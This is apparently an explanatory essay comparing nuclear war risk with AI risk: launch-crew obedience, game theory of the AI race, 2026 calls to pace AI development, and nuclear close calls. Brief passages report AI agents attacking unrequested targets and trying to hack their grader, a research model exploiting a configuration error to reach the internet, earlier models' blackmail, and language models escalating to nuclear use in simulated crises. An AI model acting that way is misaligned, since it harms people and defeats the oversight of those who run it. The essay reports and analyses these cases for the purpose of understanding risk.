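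Suppose anyway that each officer has a 0.56 probability of obeying, independently of everyone else. Both members of a two-person crew would then obey about 31% of the time (0.56 × 0.56). If each crew controlled its own share of the 400 silo missiles, about 125 would launch.

Launching the missiles takes two crews. Wiese's *The myth of the big red button*, an Air Force article, calls each crew's joint key turn a "vote". The National Park Service's *EWO Countdown* describes a former launch centre where the switches were 12 feet apart so that one person couldn't turn both. The second vote could come from another centre or from an aircraft.

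The rule guards against a rogue crew, but it also makes refusal less effective, because two willing crews can fire the missiles of the crews that refuse. A crew can try to block a launch, but several other crews can override it.

The table compares the two arrangements. For simplicity, it divides the 400 missiles into eight groups of 50, each with five launch centres, and leaves out attempts to block a launch.

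| Chance that each officer obeys | Missiles launched if each crew fires only its own | Missiles launched if any two crews can fire all 50 |
|---|---|---|
| 44% | 77 | 100 |
| 56% | 125 | 200 |
| 69% | 190 | 312 |
| 90% | 324 | 398 |

A group of 50 missiles will stay on the ground only if at least four of its five crews refuse to launch them. Even then, an aircraft might supply the missing vote. Wiese reports that the missiles can also accept launch commands entirely from the air, in case every ground crew is compromised.

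The independence assumption matters even more than the voting rule. At 56% obedience, each group has about an even chance of launching. If officers decide independently, the chance that none of the eight groups launches is only about one in 250. But if every officer judged the order the same way, because they all had the same message and news, there would be a 56% chance that all 400 missiles launched and a 44% chance that none did.

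Widespread refusal could therefore stop a strike. The criminologist Eva Whitehead, whose work the survey researchers cite, found that when some troops disobey, others more easily find the courage to do the same, and that open refusal works best. Missile crews would struggle to influence each other this way because they sit in separate underground capsules, and one crew's refusal might look to another like an equipment fault.

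Selection and training make crews more likely to obey. New crew members have typically spent two or three months training at Vandenberg, a base in California, and another month or two at their own base, according to *Appendix 4.1 Missile Combat Crew Selection Training and Duties* (2016). They rehearse launches in a simulator, and Wiese says this training continues every month. The Air Force's Personnel Reliability Program screens out both people who might launch without an order and those who "would be less likely to turn keys when ordered". The last row of the table is therefore probably more accurate for missile crews than the survey figures, though no public study has measured it.

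### One major and two senior officials

Harold Hering's case shows how this selection can work. He was an Air Force major who had rescued downed pilots in Vietnam, and in 1973 he was training to join a missile crew. Bunk's *What if the President Ordering a Nuclear Attack isn’t Sane?* recounts that he asked his instructor after class how he could know that a launch order had come from a sane president.

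The Air Force took Hering off the course. He told a board of inquiry that his oath required him to carry out only lawful orders, and the Air Force answered that he had no "need to know" how to tell whether a launch order was lawful. Hering said he did need to know, "because I am a human being". The board recommended his discharge. After two years of appeals he left the service and became a truck driver, according to Slate's *An Unsung Hero of the Nuclear Age* (2011).

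The case is well documented, because the board held a hearing and the *New York Times* reported its recommendation. But Hering never refused an order, and he said he wasn't trying to disobey a lawful one. His case is good evidence that the Air Force of the 1970s removed at least one person for having doubts. Such removals would leave fewer people in the capsules who might refuse.

The evidence about Defense Secretary James Schlesinger is much weaker. According to a famous story, he told the military in 1974 to check with him or Henry Kissinger if President Nixon gave unusual orders, especially nuclear ones. Nixon was about to lose office over Watergate and had reportedly boasted that he could pick up a telephone and kill 70 million people within 25 minutes.

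On 25 August 1974 the *New York Times* reported that Schlesinger and General George Brown, the chairman of the Joint Chiefs, had kept unusually close control of the chain of command. But the newspaper's source called the concern "hypothetical", according to TIME's *An Anonymous Trump Official Claims Insiders Are ‘Thwarting’ Him*. Schlesinger said he had been careful not to interfere with the lawful chain of command.

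The historian Stanley Kutler went further in History News Network's *The Fast One James Schlesinger Pulled on the Media*. He found no document that supports the story and concluded that it came from Schlesinger alone. Brown's message to commanders on 8 August asked for more vigilance, and the next day's messages under Schlesinger's name were routine statements of loyalty to the new president.

The Daily Beast's *The Most Patriotic Act of Treason in American History?* replies that most historians believe Schlesinger, and suggests that no one would have written such an order down. That explains why there might be no written record, but it doesn't show that he gave the order.

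General Mark Milley, then chairman of the Joint Chiefs, knowingly followed Schlesinger's example near the end of President Trump's first term, according to *Peril*, a 2021 book by Bob Woodward and Robert Costa. He reportedly told senior officers to consult him if they received an order to attack, including with nuclear weapons. The Japan Times (2021) says he asked each officer to agree aloud and considered the answer "an oath". MacDonald (2021), in *No President Should Have the Unchecked Authority to Start a Nuclear War*, points out that neither Milley nor Schlesinger had the power to make officers involve him.

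Neither president gave a nuclear order, so nobody knows whether these arrangements would have worked. They at least applied near the top of the chain of command, where one person can delay the whole strike.

### How the list of options changes the choice

If the order is likely to be carried out once given, a lot depends on whether the president gives it. The political scientist Sharon Weiner and Moritz Kütt studied that decision with a virtual-reality simulation, *The Nuclear Biscuit*. The player acts as president and learns that missiles seem to be approaching. When the journalist Borger played it for *'15 minutes to save the world'* (2021), he had less than 15 minutes to choose among three options, the mildest of which would kill at least five million people.

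Riles reports in *Inside the Nuclear Decision* that about two-thirds of participants launched simulated nuclear weapons, even when someone had warned them that the alarm might be false. The participants were Princeton students and policy professionals in Washington, according to Princeton's Program on Science and Global Security. They may differ from presidents, who are at least briefed on the procedure. The scenario also involves retaliation, so it shows how people behave when a machine indicates that they are under attack, not whether they would start a war unprovoked.

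In *When Our Minds Go Nuclear*, Slovic, Peterson and colleagues (2026) studied a first strike. They gave 2,957 American adults a story in which Iran attacks the United States, leading to a ground war that the United States expects to win. One group chose between continuing the war and dropping a nuclear bomb that would kill 100,000 Iranian civilians. The other group had the same choice, but the bomb would kill 2 million. Later, everyone chose again with both bombs as options.

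| Group | Chose a nuclear strike at first | Chose either strike when both were on the list |
|---|---|---|
| First saw the 100,000-death strike | 31.6% | 32.2% |
| First saw the 2-million-death strike | 27.6% | 40.0% |

Adding a worse option made almost no difference, but adding a smaller bomb raised support for using nuclear weapons by more than 12 percentage points. In the group offered the smaller bomb, 169 people who had preferred the ground war switched to it. One of them called it "kind of like a bargain".

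Scientific American's *In Deciding to Launch a Nuclear Strike, Humans Are Shockingly Suggestible*, written before the study came out, called this a decoy effect, in which a bad option makes another look good. The published paper rejects that label for the second group, because the option added there was the better one. The distinction matters for Elbridge Colby's plan to give presidents more limited strikes, because the experiment suggests that his critics are right to worry that some people who had refused a large strike would accept a smaller one.

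These were ordinary people answering an online survey, and most chose the ground war. But even when the story didn't mention American deaths, about one in seven chose a nuclear strike. The results also give some reason to doubt that troops would block a strike they disliked. Fewer than a third of the respondents chose a nuclear strike in the first round, while most of the active-duty troops in the Massachusetts poll said they would carry one out. The samples and scenarios differ, but many people would probably obey an order they wouldn't have given.

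In another survey experiment, Weiner found that adding "don't launch" to a list of strikes led more people to decide not to launch. Some of those who picked the least deadly strike from the strikes-only list apparently wanted no strike at all but hadn't thought to ask for that.

### AI between the sensors and the president

An AI system that helped write that list could influence the decision without controlling the launch. *Military Artificial Intelligence as a Contributor to Global Catastrophic Risk* (Maas, Lucero-Matteucci and Cooke, 2023) lists early warning, missile defence, intelligence analysis and planning among the military uses of AI. Researchers were already discussing the use of AI to manage nuclear command during the Cold War. Most near-term military uses are more mundane, such as logistics and training, but Maas and colleagues think AI used around nuclear weapons is much more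 likely than autonomous weapons to contribute to a global catastrophe.

In November 2024 Presidents Biden and Xi agreed that people should keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. The agreement was a political statement, not a treaty, and it didn't provide for inspections or define what control requires. Little seems to have filled those gaps since. The Arms Control Association's *AI and Nuclear Command* (2026) still called for agreements that would turn "a broad political principle into operational safeguards".

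The statement rules out a machine that decides to launch by itself, but not a president who bases the final decision on a machine's report. Suppose, with invented numbers, that an AI warning system detects 99% of real attacks and raises a false alarm on one day in 10,000, or about once every 27 years. Suppose also that the chance of a real attack on any given day is one in a million. The system would seem very reliable, yet only about 1% of its alarms would be real, because real attacks would be much rarer than false alarms.

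An officer who worked this out would doubt the alarm, as Stanislav Petrov doubted a Soviet one in 1983. But warning crews have very little time, and it is hard to distrust a machine that has been right every day for years. *The Influence of Psychological Factors in the Search for Strategic Stability* lists the "illusion of validity", or unjustified confidence in a judgement, among the biases that new technology may worsen.

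Crews can normally catch errors by comparing satellite reports with radar. If one AI system interprets both, the comparison is much less useful, because a single error could make the two agree. The same system might then estimate the enemy's intentions and rank the possible replies. The president could still say no, but would have to decide using information that had all passed through the same software. This kind of common-cause failure could happen even with a person in charge at every step.

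### What language models do in a simulated crisis

*AI Arms and Influence* (Payne, 2026) gives some idea of what such software might advise. Payne had three language models play the leaders of rival nuclear powers in 21 simulated crises. Each turn, both sides chose at the same time from about 30 options, from surrender to all-out nuclear war. They also announced what they intended to do, but could lie. The simulation occasionally replaced a choice with a more violent one to imitate an accident.

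| Model | Games in which it reached battlefield nuclear use | Games in which it reached threats of strategic nuclear attack | Games in which it reached all-out nuclear war |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 86% | 64% | 0% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 79% | 29% | 7% |
| GPT-5.2 | 64% | 36% | 14% |

In the games counted in the last column, Gemini deliberately chose all-out war once, by the fourth turn. GPT-5.2 reached it twice, but both times the accident rule had escalated a less severe choice. In one of those games, GPT-5.2 was mostly restrained for 18 turns, then chose a large nuclear campaign on the 19th and described the attack as "controlled".

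Time pressure seemed to make nuclear use much more likely. GPT-5.2 used nuclear weapons in 17% of its games without a deadline and in every game with one. Payne warns that only some scenarios had deadlines, so other differences between the scenarios may explain part of the change. No model chose any of the eight options that made a concession, even when it was losing.

These percentages don't measure the chance that an AI adviser would recommend a nuclear strike. The models were playing leaders in a contest that somebody had to win, and making concessions made winning less likely. Kutasov and colleagues found that Claude seemed to treat a staged dilemma as the start of a dramatic story, and a fictional nuclear crisis may well have a similar effect. Newer models have also replaced the three that were tested.

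A comparison with people would be more useful, and Payne cites a 2024 study in which Lamparth and colleagues gave language models and national security experts the same crisis between the United States and China. The models were significantly more aggressive, and the wording of the scenario strongly affected them. But people aren't reliably cautious either, since two-thirds of them launched in *The Nuclear Biscuit*.

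Payne's games also revealed a weakness that would matter in any AI adviser, hawkish or not. The models usually predicted their opponents' moves fairly well, but failed badly near a deadline. In one game, Gemini noted that GPT-5.2's empty threats might be hiding a real strike, but still forecast only another threat. GPT-5.2 launched its final attack that same turn, so Gemini's well-argued forecast would have wrongly reassured a president who read it.

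### Could software refuse?

Removing people from the launch centres might change less than it seems. If each officer already obeys 90% of the time, perfectly obedient machines would raise the number of missiles launched from 398 to 400. If the survey figure of 56% applied to missile crews, the number would double from 200 to 400. The effect of removing people therefore depends on how often real crews would obey, which nobody has measured.

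Replacing the people around the president could matter more, since they hear the president's reasons, or learn that there are none, before the order goes out. A program that checked the code and sent the order in a second would remove both the people who could make the phone call Milley reportedly wanted and the time to make it.

Software could in principle be a better check than people, because developers can train a model to reject certain orders and the threat of punishment wouldn't deter it. Claude never went to all-out war in Payne's games, although the rules allowed it. But whoever controls the training can also remove the refusal, and an enemy that learned the model might refuse would have reason to doubt the threat of retaliation. The Air Force already screens out people who might not turn the key, and it would probably judge software by the same standard.

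## Do incentives restrain the actors or push them on?

If most officers would obey a launch order, the best protection may be that almost no leader would gain from giving one. Many people think incentives are the biggest difference between the two dangers. They argue that a nuclear first strike would ruin the leader who ordered it, whereas developers benefit from each step they take towards more powerful AI.

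Yudkowsky and Soares think the nuclear powers have avoided war largely because their leaders knew that they would personally suffer too. They compare AI development to climbing a ladder in the dark, where each rung brings more money but one of them kills everyone, and nobody knows which. An AI executive would die on that rung as surely as a president would in a nuclear war, but can keep believing that the next rung is safe.

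A US president would have less to fear from bombing a country without nuclear weapons, because it couldn't destroy Washington in reply. But a leader who starts a total nuclear war has to attack a country that can destroy theirs. To do that unprovoked, they would have to misjudge the retaliation or not care about it, perhaps because of illness or delusion. Such leaders are probably very rare, but the threat of retaliation wouldn't stop one.

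### When striking first looks cheaper

The threat of retaliation can also fail to deter a sane leader. In a simple game with invented numbers, a country that strikes first loses 60, because enough enemy weapons survive to do terrible damage. A country that waits loses 100 if the enemy attacks and nothing if it doesn't.

On a quiet day the leader might put the chance of an attack at 1%. Waiting then has an expected loss of 1, and striking first would be absurd. At 60%, waiting and striking first have equal expected losses, and above that striking first looks better. In a crisis, the enemy's weapons can therefore become a reason to strike instead of a deterrent.

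The tipping point depends on how much a first strike would spare the country that launched it.

| Cost of striking first | What might explain it | Striking looks better once an attack seems more likely than |
|---|---|---|
| 30 | The strike would destroy most of the enemy's weapons | 30% |
| 60 | It would destroy some of them | 60% |
| 95 | Nearly all of them are on submarines and would survive | 95% |

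Weapons that can survive an attack make a crisis safer for both sides, since neither gains much by going first. The ability to launch a very effective first strike makes a crisis more dangerous, even for the country that has it, because its enemy knows the strike is tempting and may attack first.

Each side's fear can then increase the other's. Suppose both leaders put the chance of being attacked at 40%, and one of them loads bombers to keep them from being caught on the ground. A country about to attack would load its bombers too. If the other leader's estimate therefore rises to 65%, striking first looks better, and the first leader, who can foresee this, has more reason to fear an attack. The economist Thomas Schelling called this the reciprocal fear of surprise attack. Launch on warning is an extreme case, because a few minutes of radar data can raise the estimate close to 100%.

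Real leaders have more than two choices, and "better" here means a catastrophe of 60 instead of a likely one of 100. The officials in Pauly's war games mostly looked for other options. The two-choice game also gives leaders no reason to start a war when there is no crisis, so it supports the claim that incentives restrain them from an unprovoked attack, but it offers no such reassurance about the other ways a nuclear war could begin.

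### The race between AI developers

The AI game has two developers, A and B, who each decide whether to hold back or race. These payoffs are invented too.

| | B holds back | B races |
|---|---|---|
| **A holds back** | 5 each | A gets −2, B gets 8 |
| **A races** | A gets 8, B gets −2 | 1 each |

A does better by racing whether B holds back (8 instead of 5) or races (1 instead of −2). The same is true for B, so both race and get 1 each, though they would get 5 each if both held back. Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma.

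The nuclear game is easier to escape than the AI race. A leader who is sure that the enemy will wait wants to wait too, so honest reassurance can end the danger. But reassuring an AI developer that its rival will hold back only makes racing more rewarding. If a penalty instead lowered each developer's payoff from racing by more than 3, holding back would give the higher payoff whatever the other did, and both would end up with 5. A company could therefore sincerely ask the government to stop everyone from racing while racing as hard as it can.

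The payoffs don't include catastrophe, and a company also has reason to ignore most of the damage one would cause. If a step would earn a company $10 billion but had a one-in-1,000 chance of causing $100 trillion of damage, the expected damage would be $100 billion, ten times the gain. But a company worth $1 trillion can't lose more than that, so its own expected loss would be only $1 billion and the step would look worthwhile to the company.

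Extinction would change the payoffs, since the company's owners would die too. If everyone gets −100 whenever anyone races, as Yudkowsky and Soares more or less believe, a developer who trusts its rival to hold back does better by holding back too. So the AI race is a prisoner's dilemma only for people who think the danger is fairly small, or who think somebody else will build it anyway. Dario Amodei partly relies on the second belief. In his September essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026), he argues that declining to build AI either deprives people of its benefits or leaves it to authoritarian powers.

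### One optimist is enough

Adding more developers creates another problem, even if they all mean well. Nick Bostrom, Thomas Douglas and Anders Sandberg named it the unilateralist's curse in 2016. Suppose several scientists could each publish the genetic sequence of a dangerous virus, and each judges separately whether publishing would do more good than harm. Only one of them has to publish for the sequence to become public, so the decision falls to the most optimistic scientist, who is also the most likely to have overestimated the benefits.

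If ten developers each have an independent 5% chance of taking a dangerous step, the chance that at least one does is about 40% (1 − 0.95¹⁰). With 30 developers, it rises to about 79%, even though each is as careful as before.

Developers aren't really independent. They read much of the same research, so they may all make the same mistake or all avoid it. If their judgements matched perfectly, the risk would stay at 5%. But when one company takes a step, it puts pressure on the rest to follow.

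Bostrom and colleagues suggest that people in this position defer to the group, for example by acting only if most of the others would. That is good advice for scientists with a virus, but in the race game, a developer who follows it while one rival doesn't scores −2.

The curse also applies to nuclear weapons, since nine leaders could order a first strike. If each had a 1% chance of doing so over some period, the chance of at least one order would be nearly 9%. But people in the chain of command could refuse to carry out an order. An AI company's staff can also refuse to work on a dangerous project, but the project can often continue without them.

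### What AI companies asked for in 2026

In July 2026, employees of the leading AI companies described the race game almost exactly. *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), a statement they signed, says that each company and country faces "intense competitive pressure not to unilaterally slow" the acceleration of AI research. They asked the US government to support an international effort to develop tools for deliberately pacing automated AI development. The statement had 1,134 signatories on 28 July, according to *1,134 AI staff ask the US for a way to pace AI* (Stan, 2026), and later 1,171. They include Amodei, OpenAI's chief scientist Jakub Pachocki and Meta AI's chief scientist Shengjia Zhao.

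The signatories asked for the ability to slow down, a much weaker request than asking to slow down. Leo Gao, who works at OpenAI, wrote more bluntly in a personal comment that "no individual actor is willing to stop unilaterally."

Amodei went further in September. He had dismissed earlier calls for a pause because people could learn little from the models of 2023 about the risks of later ones. Two things changed his mind. First, AI had been advancing drastically faster since about the summer, mainly because AI was helping to build AI. Second, in what he calls the OpenAI-Hugging Face incident, a swarm of AI agents attacked targets nobody had asked them to attack and tried to hack the system grading them. The damage was minimal, but he feared that within 6 to 12 months a more capable but equally misaligned swarm could take over the entire internet.

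Under Dario Amodei's plan, each company would give outside evaluators roughly the access its own employees have, companies in democracies would agree on safety standards and limits on speed, and governments would try to coordinate with authoritarian states. Anthropic immediately committed to giving evaluators this access. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said his company would do the same (Constantin, 2026, *Sam Altman backs Dario Amodei's call to slow down*), and Elon Musk also responded favourably.

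Altman told staff that OpenAI was open to slowing down if other leading laboratories did too, according to Slashdot's *Altman Considers Slowing Down AI Development* (2026), which summarises a Bloomberg report. Bloomberg's *OpenAI CEO Sam Altman Voices Support for ‘Pacing’ AI Development* (2026) reports that he also accepted that the shift towards safety would have a downside. This is what someone would say if they wanted to get out of a prisoner's dilemma. But competitors who agree to limit what they produce may break competition law, so Amodei wanted the US government to grant a waiver.

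The first answers from Washington were discouraging. *AIPolitics 29* (Saunders, 2026) reports that David Sacks, who shaped the administration's hands-off approach to AI, told the companies to go ahead and stop pretending they needed anyone's permission. Mike Johnson, the speaker of the House, opposed a moratorium, warned about China and said that the companies were responsible for making AI safe. Sacks was right that no law forbids a company to slow down by itself. But a company that does so gets the −2 in the table, and the companies were asking for help to reach the 5.

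On 30 November Amodei published a second essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026), with five principles for a law: mandatory risk assessments, outside testing, evaluators inside companies, a speed limit on AI that improves AI, and government power to control the pace more broadly. The speed limit would be a waiting period of perhaps 60 to 90 days before a company could use a much stronger model to help build the next one. He still rejects a pause as infeasible and undesirable.

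Altman replied the same day by proposing a different kind of limit, on how much smarter than people a superintelligence may get. *Sam Altman Says He’s Deeply Concerned AI Is Progressing Too Fast* (Landymore, 2026) reports that he would raise this limit as confidence in safety grew, and that he called it "imperative to continue building smarter AI". A waiting period is easier to check, because an inspector can count days. The Information's *OpenAI’s ‘Pacing 2.0’ Problem* raises the difficulty with Altman's limit, which is that nobody has an agreed measure of how smart is too smart.

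### Is it regulatory capture?

Regulatory capture occurs when a company gets rules that serve its own interests, often by burdening its competitors. Amodei acknowledges that people have accused Anthropic of it. The Patriot Post's *Amodei Says, ‘Regulate Me, Please!’* (2026) asks who would benefit most from his proposed rules, and Terry's *Dario Amodei Again Urges Congress to Regulate AI* (2026) describes their chilly reception outside Anthropic.

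The best version of the charge concerns timing. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, accepts that a commercial race is likely to lead to the worst outcomes, but points out that Anthropic was winning the race when it asked everyone to slow down. It was also preparing to sell shares to the public and talking of a $30 trillion market. A rule that slows every company equally tends to keep the leader ahead, and a big company can afford auditors more easily than a small one.

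The details of the November plan fit the charge less well. A company seeking protection would probably want a weak federal law that replaced stricter state laws and shielded compliant companies from lawsuits. Amodei opposes both provisions. *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes him arguing that states should be free to go further in most areas and that obeying the law shouldn't protect a company from liability. The waiting period would also most hurt the company that gains most from using its own models, which may well be Anthropic.

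Showing that Anthropic would benefit from a rule doesn't show that the rule is bad, because a good rule would benefit Anthropic too. In the race game, an enforced limit raises both developers' payoffs from 1 to 5. Karpf's more useful question is who should write and enforce the rules, and it shouldn't be the company that proposed them.

### Has any company slowed down?

Incentives restrain AI developers a little, and OpenAI held back after something had gone wrong. ABC News' *OpenAI pauses some AI training after autonomous cyberattack* (2026) reports that the company paused some training in August. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* gives two reasons, the Hugging Face incident and early evidence that its Astra model might reach the "Critical" level for cyber risk. In September OpenAI paused the training of its most capable models after a research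 model used a configuration error to get limited access to the internet. KQED's *OpenAI Pauses Training of Latest Models After Agents Probed Government Sites* notes that this was the second pause in three months. Reuters' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) reports that training had resumed by late October.

In the simple game nobody ever stops, so these pauses are evidence against it. But the game leaves out the selfish reasons a company has to stop and fix the problem when it can't keep its models off the internet. The pauses don't show that OpenAI would put itself at a disadvantage to a rival for the sake of everyone else.

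Anthropic's delay is a better test, because Amodei says no incident prompted it. The company delayed pre-training (the first and largest stage of training) for its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. It moved staff to security work and fixed more than 18,000 security issues in its internal systems, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* (2026). It will also wait 14 days before using a new frontier model in research to make future models more capable.

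Those 14 days are between a sixth and a quarter of what Amodei wants the law to require. The Straits Times attributes the gap to pressure from investors. Anthropic had gone public earlier that month, and its shares had dipped below their initial price of $83. The game predicts roughly this, since a company would accept a long delay if its rivals had to delay too, but only a short one if it delayed alone.

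In *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”* (2026), Eli Lifland, who helped produce *AI 2027*, estimates how much time each step would gain. His figures are medians from his group's model, with wide uncertainty.

| Step | Estimated delay |
|---|---|
| A wait of 60 to 90 days after every improvement, starting in January 2027 | About 2 months to fully automated AI research; 3.5 to 5 months to the automation of nearly all white-collar work |
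| A 14-day wait, kept up throughout the acceleration | About 2 weeks and 4 weeks respectively |
| Starting one pre-training run six weeks late | 2 to 3 days to dangerous capabilities |

The last figure is so small because Anthropic's other research continues during the delay. Lifland thinks the figure is slightly too low. The delay may still be worthwhile because of the security work, which the model doesn't measure.

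Lifland calls the 14-day wait non-negligible and useful as practice. The mathematician Olle Häggström is much harsher in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier* (Häggström, 2026), where he compares Anthropic to a driver in thick fog near the Grand Canyon who offers to slow from 90 km/h to 85. He supposes that dangerous AI is six model generations away, in which case six 14-day waits would add at most 84 days, and less in practice because the older models keep working during each wait.

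While another leading company was delaying a training run, Koray Kavukcuoglu of Google DeepMind partly credited AI's help with research for the faster release of its Gemini models, according to a *Financial Times* report relayed by the Chinese news site 凤凰网 in *AI巨头同日表态* (2026).

Amodei's answer to this is what he calls the "race to the top". He asks new recruits to tell the companies they turned down which responsible practice made them choose Anthropic, and says those companies almost always become more interested in that practice. If he is right, caution helps a company recruit, and the payoff for holding back is higher than the game assumes. But he admits that the method works best for the leading company and that being ahead speeds up the whole field. Mowshowitz objects that Anthropic's racing makes its rivals race too, and he considers the "top" they are racing towards woefully inadequate.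 The method probably works better for spreading practices that barely delay development, such as admitting evaluators, than for getting companies to slow down.

### Could states deter each other's AI projects?

Amodei thinks an extra year or two could greatly reduce the risk. Lifland thinks the world needs many years, far longer than America's lead over China. He therefore wants the United States to pause as soon as possible and try to negotiate a slowdown with China. If neither country trusts the other, the race game applies to them too, and there is no government above them to impose the penalty.

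In *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), Dan Hendrycks of the Center for AI Safety, former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt and technology executive Alexandr Wang argue that the threat of sabotage by rivals will deter states from seeking overwhelming AI superiority. A state that saw a rival getting close would start with covert cyberattacks on its training runs and, if those failed, might bomb its data centres. They call this Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, or MAIM, after the Cold War's mutual assured destruction. To make it stable, they want states to agree on what would provoke which response, build data centres away from cities and let rivals verify what they are doing.

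The idea has some merit. Large data centres are hard to hide and easy to damage. AI models broke into the UK institute's hardened test network for a few hundred dollars, which suggests that cyber sabotage is getting cheaper. The threat also doesn't require either side to trust the other.

It does require each side to know how close the other is, which is a serious weakness. A nuclear attack is unmistakable once the warheads land, but progress in AI research happens on private computers, where rivals can't easily see it. METR's staff worked inside Anthropic with the company's cooperation, and still wouldn't have been surprised by a speed-up as low as 1.3 times or as high as 3 times. A foreign intelligence service would usually see less, so it might miss a breakthrough or attack a project that was far from one.

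Sabotage may not achieve much either. Destroying a data centre doesn't destroy the researchers' ideas or copies of the model stored elsewhere, so the attacker might have to repeat the attack every few months. A state that expected such attacks would have reasons to spread out its computers, put them underground and develop AI faster. Hendrycks and colleagues could reply that deterrence needn't be perfect, since repeated delays alone make racing less attractive.

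The threat also leads to the same calculation as the nuclear game. Suppose a state would lose 100 by falling permanently behind, and 60 by sabotaging its rival and suffering the reprisals. It would then attack once it thought its rival was more than 60% likely to win, and a rumour could be enough to raise its estimate that far. The states most likely to be in this position have nuclear weapons, and one of them might take an attack on its most valuable project as the start of a war. The White House has announced a hotline with China for reporting AI incidents, which Amodei welcomed. If a government believed what it was told, the hotline might help it find out whether a failed training run was an accident.

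## What near misses and forecasts say about likelihood

Nuclear-armed states have had only minutes to decide whether an apparent attack was real on several occasions. The four best-known cases all ended without a launch, and they are the nearest thing to data on how a nuclear war might begin. There is no such record for advanced AI, so estimates of its dangers depend much more on judgement.

### Four nuclear close calls

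On 27 October 1962, during the Cuban missile crisis, the Soviet submarine B-59, which carried one nuclear torpedo, ran out of battery power and surfaced among the American forces hunting it. The captain, Valentin Savitsky, climbed to the conning tower and met searchlights, low-flying planes and gunfire close to the boat. The National Security Archive (2022), a research institute in Washington, reconstructed what followed from officers' recollections. Savitsky thought war had begun, called for an emergency dive and ordered the crew to prepare the nuclear torpedo, but a signalling officer and his equipment were blocking the stairway. Vasily Arkhipov, the brigade's chief of staff, saw that the Americans were signalling rather than attacking and called Savitsky back, and the order never reached the officer in charge of the torpedo.

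The details are uncertain. *The Cuban Samba of the Quartet of Foxtrots* (Mozgovoi, 2002) gives the account of Vadim Orlov, who led the boat's radio intercept team. Orlov remembered Savitsky threatening to sink the Americans, then consulting Arkhipov and the political officer before deciding to surface. In 1997, Arkhipov described the night but avoided the question of nuclear weapons. In both versions, the American signals failed because Savitsky took them for an attack, and a calmer officer restrained him. That was partly luck, because the Soviet navy had sent four submarines, each with a nuclear torpedo, and Arkhipov was on only one.

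On 9 November 1979, a computer put a simulated Soviet attack on the live warning displays at NORAD, the joint American and Canadian air defence command. Odom (1979), in *NORAD False Alarm*, passed the national security adviser, Zbigniew Brzezinski, a memorandum in which Defense Secretary Harold Brown explained the incident to President Carter. Within a minute, officers at two other command centres had noticed that the evidence was inconsistent. The display showed more than 200 submarine-launched missiles on their way, but the radars were working and had detected none, and the satellites had detected no launches. An emergency conference dismissed the attack as spurious in under six minutes. Fighter aircraft and the president's airborne command post took off, but nobody raised the alert level of the nuclear forces.

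The separation between test and live systems had failed, but the independent sensors had worked. Relations with Moscow were also fairly calm, so people doubted the warning from the start, according to the Union of Concerned Scientists' *A Nuclear False Alarm that Looked Exactly Like the Real Thing*.

Brown found the episode reassuring overall because people and procedures had caught the mistake. But according to a National Security Archive headline, NORAD concluded after eight minutes that an attack was under way, which is hard to reconcile with Brown's figure of six. After three more incidents in May and June 1980, Brown told President Carter that the situation was "very serious". Worn-out computer chips had caused some of the false warnings.

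On 26 September 1983, Lieutenant Colonel Stanislav Petrov was on duty at a Soviet early-warning centre near Moscow when the satellite system reported one American missile, then four more. Sunlight reflecting off high clouds had caused the false alarm. Petrov didn't trust the new system and doubted that the United States would start a war with five missiles, so he reported a malfunction. He had no power to launch missiles himself, and his superiors might also have doubted the alarm if he had reported an attack.

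Russia's false alarm of 25 January 1995 happened because a letter wasn't passed on. Norway had written to Moscow that it would launch a rocket to study the northern lights, but the radar crews weren't told, and to them the rocket resembled a missile from an American submarine. The warning reached President Boris Yeltsin and activated his nuclear briefcase. Within minutes the crews could see that the rocket was heading away from Russia. Yeltsin did not order a launch, and some specialists doubt that he ever came close to doing so.

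### Errors and crises, not a leader bent on war

Nobody in these four cases was trying to start a total nuclear war, so the cases are poor evidence about whether one leader could start one unprovoked. They are much better evidence about how a war could begin by mistake. In 1979 and 1995, a president would have become involved only near the end, after a technician, a display, a filing error or a radar crew had caused the false alarm. Several people and machines had to fail together, so the routes to nuclear war that the world has come closest to taking are distributed, much like most of the AI pathways.

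Some of the protection in these cases was accidental, such as a blocked stairway. None of these checks would have stopped a genuine order from a president.

### What 80 years without nuclear war proves

No country has used a nuclear weapon in war since August 1945. *Can Humanity Achieve a Century of Nuclear Peace?* (Williams, Karger and colleagues, 2024) begins with the question of whether that was luck or the risk was always low.

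We can answer part of this question from the historical record. Suppose someone initially considered three values for the yearly risk of nuclear war equally likely. The last column shows the probability they should assign to each value after 80 years without a nuclear war.

| Yearly risk | Chance of 80 years without a war | Belief at the start | Belief after 80 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 1.7% | 33% | 1% |
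| 1% | 45% | 33% | 32% |
| 0.1% | 92% | 33% | 67% |

A 5% yearly risk is now very hard to believe, but the record favours 0.1% over 1% by only about two to one. Someone who began by thinking 1% much more plausible than 0.1% could reasonably still think so. The difference matters because, if the yearly risk stays where it is, the chance of a nuclear war in the next 80 years is about 8% at a yearly risk of 0.1% and 55% at 1%.

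The four close calls also leave the likelihood of a nuclear launch uncertain. All four ended safely, but there would have been a 66% chance of that even if each had carried a 10% chance of a launch.

The historical record is also subject to an observer selection effect. If a war had killed everybody, nobody would be left to examine the record, so anyone who examines it will find no extinction, however high the risk was. The effect is weaker for a nuclear war that left billions alive, because most survivors could have observed it.

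### Why AI has no comparable record

For most of those 80 years, nuclear weapons could have killed many millions of people on any given day. A comparable record for AI would consist of years in which a system could have caused a global catastrophe but didn't. The *International AI Safety Report* of 2026 judged that current systems can't cause a loss of control, as Axios noted. If that judgement is right, there have been no such years for an AI takeover.

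The absence of an AI catastrophe so far therefore provides almost no evidence about how dangerous stronger systems would be, since Yudkowsky and Soares would have predicted it, and so would Narayanan and Kapoor.

AI capabilities can also increase suddenly. A forecast of GPT-6 Astra's abilities based on GPT-5.6 Sol's failures on the UK AI Security Institute's hardest network would have been badly wrong. Alarming results can mislead too, because a flaw in a weak model may disappear in a stronger one, as the blackmail did in later Claude models.

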